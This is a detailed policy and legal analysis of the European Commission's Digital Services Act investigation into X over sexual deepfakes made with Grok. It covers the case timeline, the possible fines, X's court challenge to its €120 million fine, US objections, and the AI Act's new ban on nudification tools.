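Little of the Grok case has taken place in public since it opened. The European Commission's list has only one later entry for X, which concerns the December 2025 fine. The Commission has been much more active elsewhere.

| 2026 | X | Other main steps under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| January | Grok case opened; recommender case extended | WhatsApp designated |
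| February | – | Findings against TikTok; Shein case opened |
| March | – | Findings against four pornography sites; Snapchat case opened |
| April | – | Findings against Meta |
| May | – | Temu fined |
| June | Board's opinion on X's plan for the earlier breaches | – |
| July | Plan accepted | Findings against Meta and TikTok; AliExpress fined |
| August | – | ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox designated |
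| September | – | – |
| October | – | Booking.com case opened; Temu's plan accepted |
| November | – | Findings against TikTok |
| December, to the 3rd | – | Findings against Meta |

Officials may have kept working on Grok during the months with no entries, because the list is incomplete. It leaves out the September 2025 request for information about Grok and the January 2026 retention order, both of which the Commission had confirmed. X may therefore have received further requests since January that the public hasn't heard about. The Commission also doesn't discuss what it finds while it is investigating, as Virkkunen (2025) told Parliament in *Parliamentary question*.

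By contrast, the Commission announces preliminary findings in a press release. The list contained no preliminary findings on Grok as of 6 November, and Vergnolle still considered the outcome open on 3 December.

The Commission has not issued preliminary findings on X's recommender systems either, the other part of the investigation it announced in January. When it fined X in December 2025, the Commission said it was still investigating the spread of illegal content and X's measures against information manipulation. X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system then gave officials something new to study after they had already spent two years on the case.

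The Commission's retention order requires X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online. The Commission had not announced an extension by early December, but it could still do so. It did not announce the previous extension until 8 January 2026, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it will let the order expire.

If the order lapses on 31 December, the investigation will continue, but X will be freer to delete documents. It would still have to keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for three years. That duty might not cover an engineer's messages about whether to delay the photo editor, which could be some of the most useful evidence in the case. Extending the order would take the Commission very little effort, and letting it lapse would be safe only if the Commission already had copies of everything it was likely to need.

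### How the Commission has judged other platforms

The Commission's cases against other platforms give an idea of what it might conclude about Grok, since they involve the same duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the findings in those cases are provisional, and the companies dispute some of them.

The Commission expects a platform to assess the risks of its own service. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for CCDH, Sarah K (2026) describes how Temu relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether its own recommender system promoted illegal products. In its final decision, the Commission treated this as a failure. X's 2025 report similarly discussed AI-generated abuse as a general trend and did not mention Grok.

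The Commission also expects platforms to consider external evidence. According to Sarah K, in April 2026 it called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered external evidence of how many such children were on the platforms. This could be a problem for X, because its method for rating risks relies heavily on its own removals and user reports. By the summer of 2025, people were complaining publicly that Grok would undress women in photos.

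The findings against TikTok from 6 November concern its "For You" feed, which selects videos for each user. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone watches a certain kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission complained that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm could lead people into such "rabbit holes". Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that the system treats repeated viewing as a positive sign of interest.

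So the Commission looked at both the harmful videos, which other people had made, and what TikTok's software added to the harm. Grok's link to the harm is more direct, because Grok made the images itself.

The European Commission's findings against Meta from 3 December, on scam advertisements, are the most detailed comparison. The Commission wrote that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was, and that it had neglected recurring tactics, including advertisements with AI-generated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. For Grok, the equivalent would be the ordinary requests that users kept making, such as to put a woman in a bikini.

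*Reducing the risk.* The Commission concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience, because the risk of scams had remained largely the same in Meta's first four yearly assessments. X had a warning too, in the Taylor Swift images of early 2024. But Meta had years to deal with a known problem, whereas X restricted the photo editor within weeks of launching it, so the Commission would find it easier to show that X failed to prepare than that it ignored the problem for years.

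The Commission also listed changes that Meta could make, including verifying advertisers, training ad reviewers and sharing warning signs with banks. It could do the same for X, perhaps suggesting that X test Grok with abusive requests before each release and make its filters work the same way on the @grok account and in the Grok tab.

In February the Commission had objected to TikTok's "addictive design", especially the endless supply of new videos, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok already offered limits on screen time, but the researcher Cecilia Isola, quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), understood the findings to mean that such steps were not enough. The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design. By that reasoning, X's decision to limit image editing to paying users would count for little,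 because it left the feature unchanged.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", and it also disputes the November findings. The courts may eventually narrow the Commission's reading of the law. Neither the TikTok findings nor the findings on Meta's scam advertisements focus on the duty to assess a new feature before launch, so they are a weaker guide to that part of the Grok case. The TikTok Lite case would be the closest precedent, but it ended in commitments, without a ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law.

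### How long other cases took

The dates in the European Commission's list and the December press release on Meta show how long each case took to reach preliminary findings. The two open cases run to 3 December 2026.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, advertising, data access | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | 6.8 |
| Temu: illegal products | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | 8.9 |
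| Pornhub: protection of minors | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | 10.0 |
| TikTok: addictive design | 19 Feb 2024 | 6 Feb 2026 | 23.6 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | 30 Apr 2024 | 3 Dec 2026 | 31.1 |
| TikTok: rabbit holes | 19 Feb 2024 | 6 Nov 2026 | 32.6 |
| X: Grok | 26 Jan 2026 | None | 10.2 so far |
| X: illegal content, recommender systems | 18 Dec 2023 | None | 35.5 so far |

X's first case produced the quickest result, but it is a poor guide to the timing of the Grok case because that result covered the parts that were easiest to check. The Temu and Pornhub cases are better comparisons, because the Commission criticised both platforms' risk assessments and still reached findings within ten months. At their pace, findings on Grok would have come in October or November 2026. At the pace of the two TikTok cases, they would come in January or October 2028.

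The Grok case probably falls in between. To show that TikTok's feed harms people's mental health, the Commission needed evidence about how the design affects users over time. Much of the Grok case is simpler, since the images exist and the Commission knows whether X sent it an assessment before launch. Judging the safeguards is harder, because X has changed them several times and they differ between the forms of Grok.

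The Commission could also split the case, as it did with the first one against X. If X did no assessment, the Commission could issue findings on that first and decide later whether the safeguards were adequate.

Regulators elsewhere have been faster. According to Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*, Canada's privacy commissioner launched an investigation of the Grok deepfakes in January and announced on 11 June that the companies had violated Canadian privacy law and that their changes did not go far enough. His question was narrower than the Commission's. He mainly had to decide whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information, not how X manages risk across its whole platform. Still, he had to get information from the same companies about the same images, and he reached his findings in five months.

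### Why there are no findings yet

Gathering evidence explains part of the delay. The Commission has to request internal documents from the companies, read them and often ask again. The companies have also kept changing Grok, so officials must establish when each safeguard was in place. But the Commission had a head start, because it was already asking about Grok four months before it opened the case.

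X's right to defend itself probably explains less of the delay. The company gets access to the file and replies to the accusations only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings, so these steps cannot have delayed the findings directly. They may have done so indirectly, because officials want findings that will survive X's reply and a possible appeal. X has already challenged its first fine in court, so the Commission has reason to expect another challenge.

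The Grok case seems to be waiting its turn, and the Commission's workload fits the dates well as an explanation. All the preliminary findings that the Commission issued between February and early December 2026 came in cases it had opened before Grok's. The cases it opened later in the year, against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com, had not reached findings by 6 November either. The Commission did promise in January to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority", but Virkkunen had used the same phrase in 2025 about all of the open DSA cases.

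Many people suspect political pressure. On the day the case opened, Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the investigation risked "another wave of criticism from the White House". The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that by July the Digital Services Act had come under "fierce attack" in the United States. Early in the year, experts told DW that they questioned how hard the Commission would push. Virkkunen told Euronews in January that the EU and the United States should treat their differences over digital rules respectfully and not turn them into a confrontation.

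The Commission's record in 2026 gives mixed support to this explanation. It issued preliminary findings against Meta, an American company, in April, July and December, so American pressure has not stopped it from issuing such findings. But the only two companies it fined under the DSA between January and early November, Temu and AliExpress, have Chinese owners. Two fines are too few to show a pattern, and both cases began before the Grok case.

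X may also be a special case, because Musk is more prominent in American politics than the owners of most other platforms. Nothing published so far shows that the Commission has held back findings on Grok for political reasons. The political explanation would become more convincing if the Commission finished its case against Shein, a Chinese-founded company, before the Grok case, which it opened three weeks earlier.

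## Possible penalties and the court challenge to X's first fine

If the Commission finds that X broke the DSA over Grok, it can fine X up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit could be little more than €120 million or well over €1 billion, depending on whether the law counts only X's revenue or also the revenue of other companies Musk controls. The Commission took the broader view in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for other breaches. X, its parent companies and Musk are challenging that decision at the EU's General Court, and the US government has asked to support them.

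### Fines and daily payments

The DSA's articles on penalties, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), allow the Commission to impose two kinds of fine and a daily penalty payment. Under a separate procedure, a court can restrict access to a platform.

| Sanction | Article | Ceiling | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a breach | 74(1) | 6% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year | Breaking a DSA duty, an interim order or a binding commitment |
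| Fine for obstructing the investigation | 74(2) | 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover | Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing an inspection, or disobeying a retention order |
| Periodic penalty payment | 76 | 5% of average daily income or turnover, for each day | Failing to obey certain Commission decisions |
| Temporary restriction of access | 82 and 51(3) | Four weeks at a time | A continuing breach that causes serious harm, after everything else has failed |

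To impose either kind of fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence would be easier to prove in the Grok case, because X's own risk reports had described sexual deepfakes as a growing problem and the Commission would not need evidence that anyone at X wanted the photo editor to undress people.

The 1% fine protects the investigation. X would risk this fine if it gave a misleading answer about whether it had assessed Grok's risks, or if it deleted documents covered by the retention order. A company might prefer a 1% fine to handing over documents that could lead to a 6% one. To discourage this, the Commission can demand the information in a formal decision and impose a penalty for each day the company refuses.

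Periodic penalty payments are meant to force a company to act, so they start only after it has disobeyed a decision. X cannot owe any for the images Grok made in January 2026, but it could if the Commission ordered it to fix Grok and it missed the deadline. Once the company complies, the Commission can reduce the total owed.

The Commission still has time to fine X over Grok, despite the slow pace of the case. Article 77 gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing breach, and formal steps in the investigation restart that period.

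### Why the EU cannot simply ban X

News reports often say that the EU can ban platforms that repeatedly break the DSA. The law contains no such penalty. Under the final text of the European Union's regulation, the Commission cannot block a platform itself, and the route to a temporary restriction has several steps:

1. The Commission must have exhausted its own powers to end the breach. The breach must still be causing serious harm that no other EU or national power could prevent.
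2. The Commission gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment, and can then ask the national coordinator to act.
3. The coordinator requires the company's management to adopt a plan for ending the breach.
4. If that fails, and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access.
5. The court can order a restriction for four weeks. It can allow extensions of the same length, but must limit their number.

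This test requires a crime that threatens people's safety, however many times a platform has broken the rules before. A platform could break the rules on advertising repositories ten times without meeting it.

Grok could come closer, because the DSA's recitals mention child sexual abuse offences as examples of crimes that threaten life or safety, although they do so when explaining a different article. Sexual deepfakes of adults fit the wording less clearly. But X has restricted Grok since January and the Commission has not yet used even its interim powers, so the first condition is far from being met. If the Commission wanted to stop a dangerous Grok feature quickly, it would be far simpler to order X to switch it off than to seek a restriction on the whole platform.

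### How the Commission arrived at €120 million

X has received only one DSA fine, on 5 December 2025. The European Commission set a separate amount for each of three breaches. The US House Judiciary Committee has put the Commission's 183-page decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), online with some company figures blacked out.

| Breach | Article | Fine | Nature of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
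| Misleading users with the blue checkmark | 25(1) | €45 million | Particularly serious |
| Inadequate advertising repository | 39 | €35 million | Serious |
| Obstructing researchers' access to public data | 40(12) | €40 million | Serious |

The Commission considered the checkmark the worst of the three violations because the DSA expressly prohibits deceptive design and X's users suffered the harm directly. It described the other two duties as procedural. Breaking them harms researchers and supervisors directly, and ordinary users only indirectly.

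The Commission then weighed how serious the breaches were. X had more than twice the number of EU users needed to qualify as a very large online platform, and it behaved the same way throughout the EU. X might also have profited from the breaches, for instance by selling checkmarks. All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission called a medium duration. It found no aggravating circumstances. The only mitigating circumstance it found was that the DSA was new and this was the first non-compliance decision under it.

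The Commission listed these factors and then named three round sums for X, without giving a formula for calculating them. An outsider therefore cannot work out why the amount for deceiving users was €45 million and not €60 million. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission usually follows published guidelines and starts from a share of the company's sales in the affected market.

The Commission used turnover only to check that the fines were below the 6% ceiling, not to set the amounts. The press release, reprinted by EU Reporter, mentions only the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches as the basis for the amounts. The Commission also considered Musk's wealth less directly, arguing that a fine on a business of the size he controls had to be "significant" to deter it.

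Several of these factors would count against X in the Grok case. Sexual deepfakes directly harm the people in them, much more severely than a misleading checkmark harms someone who trusts it. The DSA's novelty would also be a weaker excuse, since the Commission has now fined X, Temu and AliExpress. The duration might help X, because the photo editor launched only in December 2025 and X restricted it within weeks. But the Commission could still find that the breach began with one of Grok's earlier functions or continued after the restrictions.

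It is less clear whether X would count as a repeat offender. The Commission did not consider recurrence in 2025 because it had never issued a decision against X before. X launched the photo editor about three weeks after receiving that decision, but the Grok case concerns different duties, so X could reasonably argue that failing to assess the risks of an image editor doesn't repeat a breach involving checkmarks or advertisements.

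### Whose turnover counts

The DSA allows the Commission to fine "the provider" of a platform but doesn't define "provider". X argued that only XIUC, its Irish company, was the provider. In 2023 the Commission had designated X as a very large online platform in a decision addressed only to XIUC, and X said that a decision binds only its addressees. X also pointed out that the DSA uses "provider" and not "undertaking", the broader term in competition law.

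The European Commission replied that it had designated a service, not a company, and that it had no power to investigate who controlled that service before the designation. It interpreted "provider" as the whole economic unit that offers the service, whatever its legal structure. The Commission reasoned that duties imposed only on a subsidiary would achieve little if the parent company made the real decisions.

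The Commission cited Musk's posts announcing changes to the checkmark and to Twitter's data-access fees to show that he made such decisions. XIUC had itself stated that "Elon Musk ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." In May 2025, X told the Commission that XIUC would have exclusive authority over the service in the EU, but this did not change the Commission's mind.

In 2024 the Commission initially treated Musk and every company he controlled as one "Musk Group", including SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and Neuralink, which develops brain implants. The final decision named only XIUC, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, and made them jointly liable, so the Commission can demand the full amount from any of them.

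The ceiling on fines depends on which companies' turnover counts. The DSA uses the definition of turnover in the EU's merger rules, which combine the revenue of companies linked by control, such as a majority of the votes. The Commission concluded that the relevant turnover was that of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". It asked for that figure, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings. The fines were below 6% of even this smaller figure, so the Commission did not have to decide whether the revenue of Neuralink, for example, counted.

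Tesla's revenue would probably not count toward a fine. According to Techyes' *X twitter digital services act violation fines* (2024), officials considering the revenue of Musk's other companies would have left Tesla out because its shares trade publicly. SpaceX also went public on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). That alone would not exclude its revenue, because the test under the merger rules is who controls a company. SpaceX's draft prospectus, *S-1/A#1*, states that the company would be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules.

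Since the first decision, SpaceX has also come to own the whole chain of companies above XIUC. EU competition law presumes that a parent with 100% of a subsidiary's shares controls its conduct, unless the parent proves otherwise. The Commission could therefore include SpaceX in a Grok decision as X's parent without first showing that all of Musk's businesses form one unit.

SpaceX could object that it bought xAI and X only on 2 February 2026, after Grok had made most of the images researchers counted. EU case law gives this objection some support. In the 2014 YKK case, about a cartel of zip makers, the Court of Justice held that the ceiling on a fine for the period before a takeover depends on the acquired company's turnover, not its new owner's. The Commission could answer that Musk already controlled both sides of the deal, as SpaceX has told investors.

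### The ceilings in euros

The decision blacks out X Holdings' turnover for 2024 but still gives away a minimum. The Commission wrote that the three fines together, €120 million, did not exceed 6% of it. X Holdings' turnover must therefore have been at least:

- €120 million ÷ 0.06 = €2 billion, or about $2.16 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used

The ceiling depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so a decision in 2027 would use the SpaceX group's accounts for 2026. That year is not over, so the table assumes turnover of €20 billion, an illustrative round number, not a figure SpaceX has reported. Each €1 billion above or below that figure would raise or lower the ceiling by €60 million.

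| | X Holdings alone | SpaceX group |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €2 billion (minimum for 2024) | €20 billion (assumed) |
| Maximum fine for a breach (6%) | €120 million | €1.2 billion |
| Maximum fine for obstruction (1%) | €20 million | €200 million |
| Maximum payment per day (5%) | About €274,000 | About €2.74 million |
| The same payment for 30 days | About €8.2 million | About €82 million |

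The daily figure for the group is 5% of €20 billion divided by 365. Whatever its turnover, a company would have to pay the daily maximum for 438 days before the total matched the largest possible fine. The daily payments are therefore more useful for enforcing a deadline than for punishing a company that refuses to comply.

The total fine could exceed 6% of turnover, because the European Commission wrote in 2025 that the ceiling applied to each breach individually. If it found separate breaches of the duty to assess Grok's risks and the duty to reduce them, the theoretical maximum on the assumed turnover would be €2.4 billion. But fines must also be proportionate, and the two duties overlap so much here that X would certainly object to paying the maximum twice.

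The first fine was far below these limits. Its largest part, €45 million, was at most 2.25% of X Holdings' turnover, and the Commission expected the turnover of Musk's whole unit to be much higher. If the Commission used similar reasoning for Grok, the higher ceiling would allow a larger fine but would not require one.

### What SpaceX tells its investors

SpaceX warned investors about Grok in the documents for its 2026 stock-market listing. According to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), the company disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised content depicting children. It warned that the resulting inquiries could lead to legal claims and official penalties, and could shut it out of some markets, as had happened before. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily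 blocked Grok in January.

It was unclear whether all of SpaceX or only its AI business could lose access to a market. In the EU, a DSA restriction on X would not by itself stop SpaceX from launching satellites or selling internet connections, but SpaceX might have to pay a fine with money earned from rockets.

SpaceX also named Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes the filing's warning that such features may lead to enforcement actions, user or advertiser backlash, and limits on selling products in some countries. The warning shows that by the spring of 2026 SpaceX considered regulation of Grok serious enough to disclose to investors. It is not an admission that Grok broke the law, because companies list many dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

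As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images from Grok, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a repost of a WIRED article. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that the amount was $354 million by August. It could have fallen because cases were settled or estimates were lowered.

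Neither sum is a forecast of a DSA fine. The provision in the August filing covered losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable". SpaceX could hardly estimate a fine over Grok without preliminary findings from the Commission, so the provision may include nothing for such a fine.

### The changes X agreed to make

The December 2025 decision also required X to end the three breaches. X had to submit an action plan for the advertising repository and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted the plan on 15 July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*.

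X promised a better and faster search tool for advertisements, more information about each one, and access through an interface that other software can use. It will screen researchers' applications more quickly, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and change its terms so that they no longer forbid these researchers to collect such data automatically. The European Commission gave X six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes. X must then submit an independent audit and carry out any recommendations in it.

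The European Board for Digital Services had found the proposed changes partially adequate but judged the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. If X fails to carry out the plan properly, the Commission can impose the daily payments described above.

The plan does not cover the blue checkmark because the DSA reserves this procedure for the special duties of very large platforms, and the ban on deceptive design also applies to smaller ones. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to do it. The Commission suggested that X stop calling users "verified" when nobody had reliably verified them.

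The duties at issue in the Grok case are among those special duties, so if the Commission found a breach, X would have to write another action plan, submit to another audit and wait for the Board's opinion. The first plan could also help produce evidence about Grok, because from January 2027 researchers with proper access to X's public data could try to measure how many sexual deepfakes still reach users in the EU. None of the counts from early 2026 established that number.

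### Three cases at the General Court

The General Court registered three actions against the fine on 16 February 2026, according to *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026). XIUC and X Holdings filed one jointly (T-114/26), X.AI Holdings filed another (T-120/26), and Musk filed the third (T-121/26). Musk wants the court to annul the decision and order the Commission to pay his costs, according to Azernews' *Musk appeals to court to overturn EU's €120M fine* (2026).

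While the case is running, the applicants must still either pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. They also face some risk of a larger fine, because Article 81 of the DSA allows the EU's courts to raise a fine as well as lower or cancel it.

*Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the notice of X.AI Holdings' case, is the fullest public summary of the arguments. The company makes eight pleas, or legal arguments.

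The first three concern liability. X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission never notified it of a designation decision, that the term "provider" does not cover every shareholder or affiliate, and that the competition-law concept of a single economic unit does not apply under the DSA. Even if it applied, the company says, the Commission failed to prove that Musk and the three companies formed such a unit. It adds that treating separate companies as one is justified only when someone has misused the corporate form.

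In the fourth plea, X.AI Holdings says the Commission did not properly notify it of the accusations, relied on undisclosed evidence, and denied it full access to the file. The complaint about notification is more plausible because the company became X's parent eight months after the preliminary findings, although XIUC had received the findings and replied to them. In a statement reported by Bitdefender, X accuses the Commission of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and "prosecutorial bias".

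Three more pleas dispute the Commission's reading of the rules on deceptive design, advertising repositories and researchers' access. The last plea challenges the fine. X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, used the wrong parameters and failed to allow for how new the alleged breaches were. It also argues that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. This last argument has some merit, since X.AI Holdings took over X only in March 2025, about 19 months after the alleged breaches began.

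The decision contradicts X on the novelty of the law, because the Commission expressly treated that novelty as a mitigating factor. The court could still find that the Commission gave it too little weight. No calculation has been published, so nobody can tell how much it reduced the fine.

The Commission had already answered some of these points about liability in its decision. X had relied on the Sumal judgment, in which the Court of Justice required a link between a subsidiary's business and its parent's breach before the subsidiary could be liable. The Commission replied that the judgment concerned liability passing down from a parent to a subsidiary, and that competition law does not require that link when liability passes up to the parent. The reply is convincing within competition law, but the General Court must first decide whether to apply the whole doctrine under the DSA.

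### The US government's objections

On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes the case as the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court. The court must decide whether the United States has a sufficient interest in the result. If it does, the US government can support X's and Musk's request for annulment but cannot ask for a different outcome.

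Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general at the US Justice Department, accused the Commission of targeting American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The department also invokes the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts or legal breaches. It objects that the Commission extended its scrutiny to Musk as a private individual and to unrelated American companies he owns.

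The jurisdiction argument is weak for the service itself. The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based, X has a very large number of users there, and XIUC, one of the companies the Commission fined, is Irish. The argument is stronger for the American parent companies and for Musk, who do not directly run the service in Europe.

The objection about unrelated companies fits the Commission's position in 2024 better than its final decision, which did not fine SpaceX, Neuralink or The Boring Company. The department also says the fine was "based on" the turnover of Musk's economic unit or X Holdings, but the words it quotes come from a passage in which the Commission was checking the fine against the legal maximum. The Commission did claim the right to count the turnover of everything in that unit, however, so the Americans have reason to worry about later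 and larger fines.

American officials also accuse the EU of censorship. ADF International, a legal organisation that backs X's appeal, likewise calls the DSA an "online censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). Musk responded to the fine by writing that the EU "should be abolished", according to Business Standard (2025).

The charge does not fit the December decision well. The Commission objected to a misleading badge, a search tool that hardly worked and obstacles to research. It did not order X to delete a post or suspend a user, and two of its three remedies would make more information public. X.AI Holdings argues more narrowly that the Commission's interpretation of the rule on deceptive design conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free expression.

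It would be difficult to argue that asking X to prevent non-consensual sexual deepfakes is an attack on free speech, although that charge might seem more natural in the Grok case because it concerns content. The United States itself made publishing such images a crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025. The argument would be stronger against the part of the investigation about recommender systems, if the Commission ended up telling X to show people fewer posts that are legal but harmful.

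The Commission has replied only briefly in public. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). He also said the Commission was enforcing the law objectively, had plenty of evidence and did not expect the dispute to affect tariff talks. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) quotes him as saying the judges were "fully independent". In these remarks he did not address the argument about the corporate veil. The Commission is relying on its decision to answer that argument.

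### What the court could change for Grok

Only some of the arguments before the General Court matter to a possible Grok fine.

| Argument | Could it affect a Grok fine? |
|---|---|
| The Commission designated X in a decision addressed only to XIUC | Yes, because the same designation underlies the Grok case |
| "Provider" does not include parent companies or Musk | Yes |
| The EU has no jurisdiction over American owners | Yes |
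| The Commission must explain its fines better | Yes, if the court asks for a clearer method |
| A company should not pay for breaches before it existed or became the owner | Yes, particularly for SpaceX |
| The Commission withheld evidence or failed to notify accusations | Only if it repeats the mistake |
| The DSA and the alleged breaches were too new | Much less than in 2025 |
| The Commission misread the rules on checkmarks, advertisements and researchers | No, because the Grok case concerns other duties |

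Losing on the meaning of "provider" would hurt the Commission most, because it could no longer make Musk or the parent companies pay and would have to collect from XIUC. The maximum fine might still be high. In February 2025, in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine under EU data protection law depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking to which a company belongs. The Commission cites that judgment in its decision. If the General Court applied the same rule to the DSA, the maximum fine on XIUC alone could still be based on SpaceX's revenue.

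The procedural complaints are the easiest for the Commission to deal with in advance. It has not yet issued preliminary findings on Grok, so it can send those findings to every company it may want to fine, including SpaceX, and give each one the evidence and time to reply.

The court is not considering whether X assessed Grok's risks or had adequate safeguards, so a complete victory for X would not settle either question. The Commission could fine X over Grok before the court rules. If the court then rejected the Commission's view of who the provider is, X and SpaceX could use that ruling to challenge the new fine.

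## Other laws applied to Grok's sexual images in Europe

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI tools that make sexual deepfakes, including general image generators with inadequate safeguards. The ban could apply to Grok, including its separate app, which the DSA case may not cover. But the images of January 2026 predate the ban, and it generally does not cover pictures of people in bikinis. Irish, French and British authorities are examining the January images under data protection, criminal and online safety law.

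### Why the Commission did not use the AI Act in January

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets rules for companies that develop AI or use it professionally. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and in January 2026 no part of it gave the Commission a practical way to act against Grok's images.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in January 2026 | Relevance to sexual deepfakes |
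|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | In effect since February 2025 | The list included social scoring and harmful manipulation, but not sexual deepfakes |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | In effect since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026 | Mostly documentation and copyright, with risk duties for the most powerful models |
| Marking and labelling AI content | Not yet in effect | Would identify an image as fake, but not prevent it |
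| Duties for high-risk systems | Not yet in effect | Image generators are not on the high-risk list |

The rules on general-purpose models came closest to covering the case, since xAI's models power Grok. But they mainly govern the model itself, and the harm in January came largely from how X had built Grok into its social network.

The DSA avoided these problems because the Commission could already enforce it against X and the law's duties covered the decision to put an image editor on the platform.

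### How the ban became law

In late 2025, before the surge in Grok images, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act meant mainly to simplify the law for businesses and delay some of its duties. After the surge, MEPs called for a ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photos. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

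The omnibus was already going through Parliament, so legislators could add a ban to it without starting a new law. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped steer the package through, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. He told Euronews (2026) that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the omnibus was an opportunity to fill it.

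Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). They signed the law on 8 July. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the scandal, which is fast by EU standards.

### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two banned practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as the 2011 EU directive defines it.

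For providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, the ban applies in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation matters for Grok because, without it, a company could escape the ban by selling a general photo editor and saying it never meant anyone to undress people with it.

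The ban also applies to "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material. A man who uses Grok to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague for his own amusement would generally not be a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. He might still be committing a crime under national law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the sharing of certain sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

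The recitals explain that intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. They exclude realistic pictures of partial nudity that do not reveal these parts or show sexually explicit activity. They also exclude cartoonish images, pictures of people who cannot be identified, and edits that only brighten an existing nude photo or change its background. Medical uses and virtual fitting rooms remain legal under certain conditions. Police can generate CSAM for an investigation where national law allows it, and testers can do so to check whether a system complies.

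Applied to the kinds of pictures people requested from Grok, the ban works out roughly as follows:

| Picture | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a real woman, made without her consent | Yes |
| The same woman in transparent clothes that show her breasts | Probably |
| The same woman in an ordinary bikini | Generally not |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
| Child in a bikini | Generally not, unless the picture meets the directive's definition of CSAM |

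Many of the three million images that researchers counted in January showed people in bikinis or underwear. Most of these would fall outside the ban's definition, though some skimpy swimwear might count as exposing the buttocks. The DSA case has no such limit, because it also covers gender-based violence and harm to well-being.

### Who enforces the ban, and the fines

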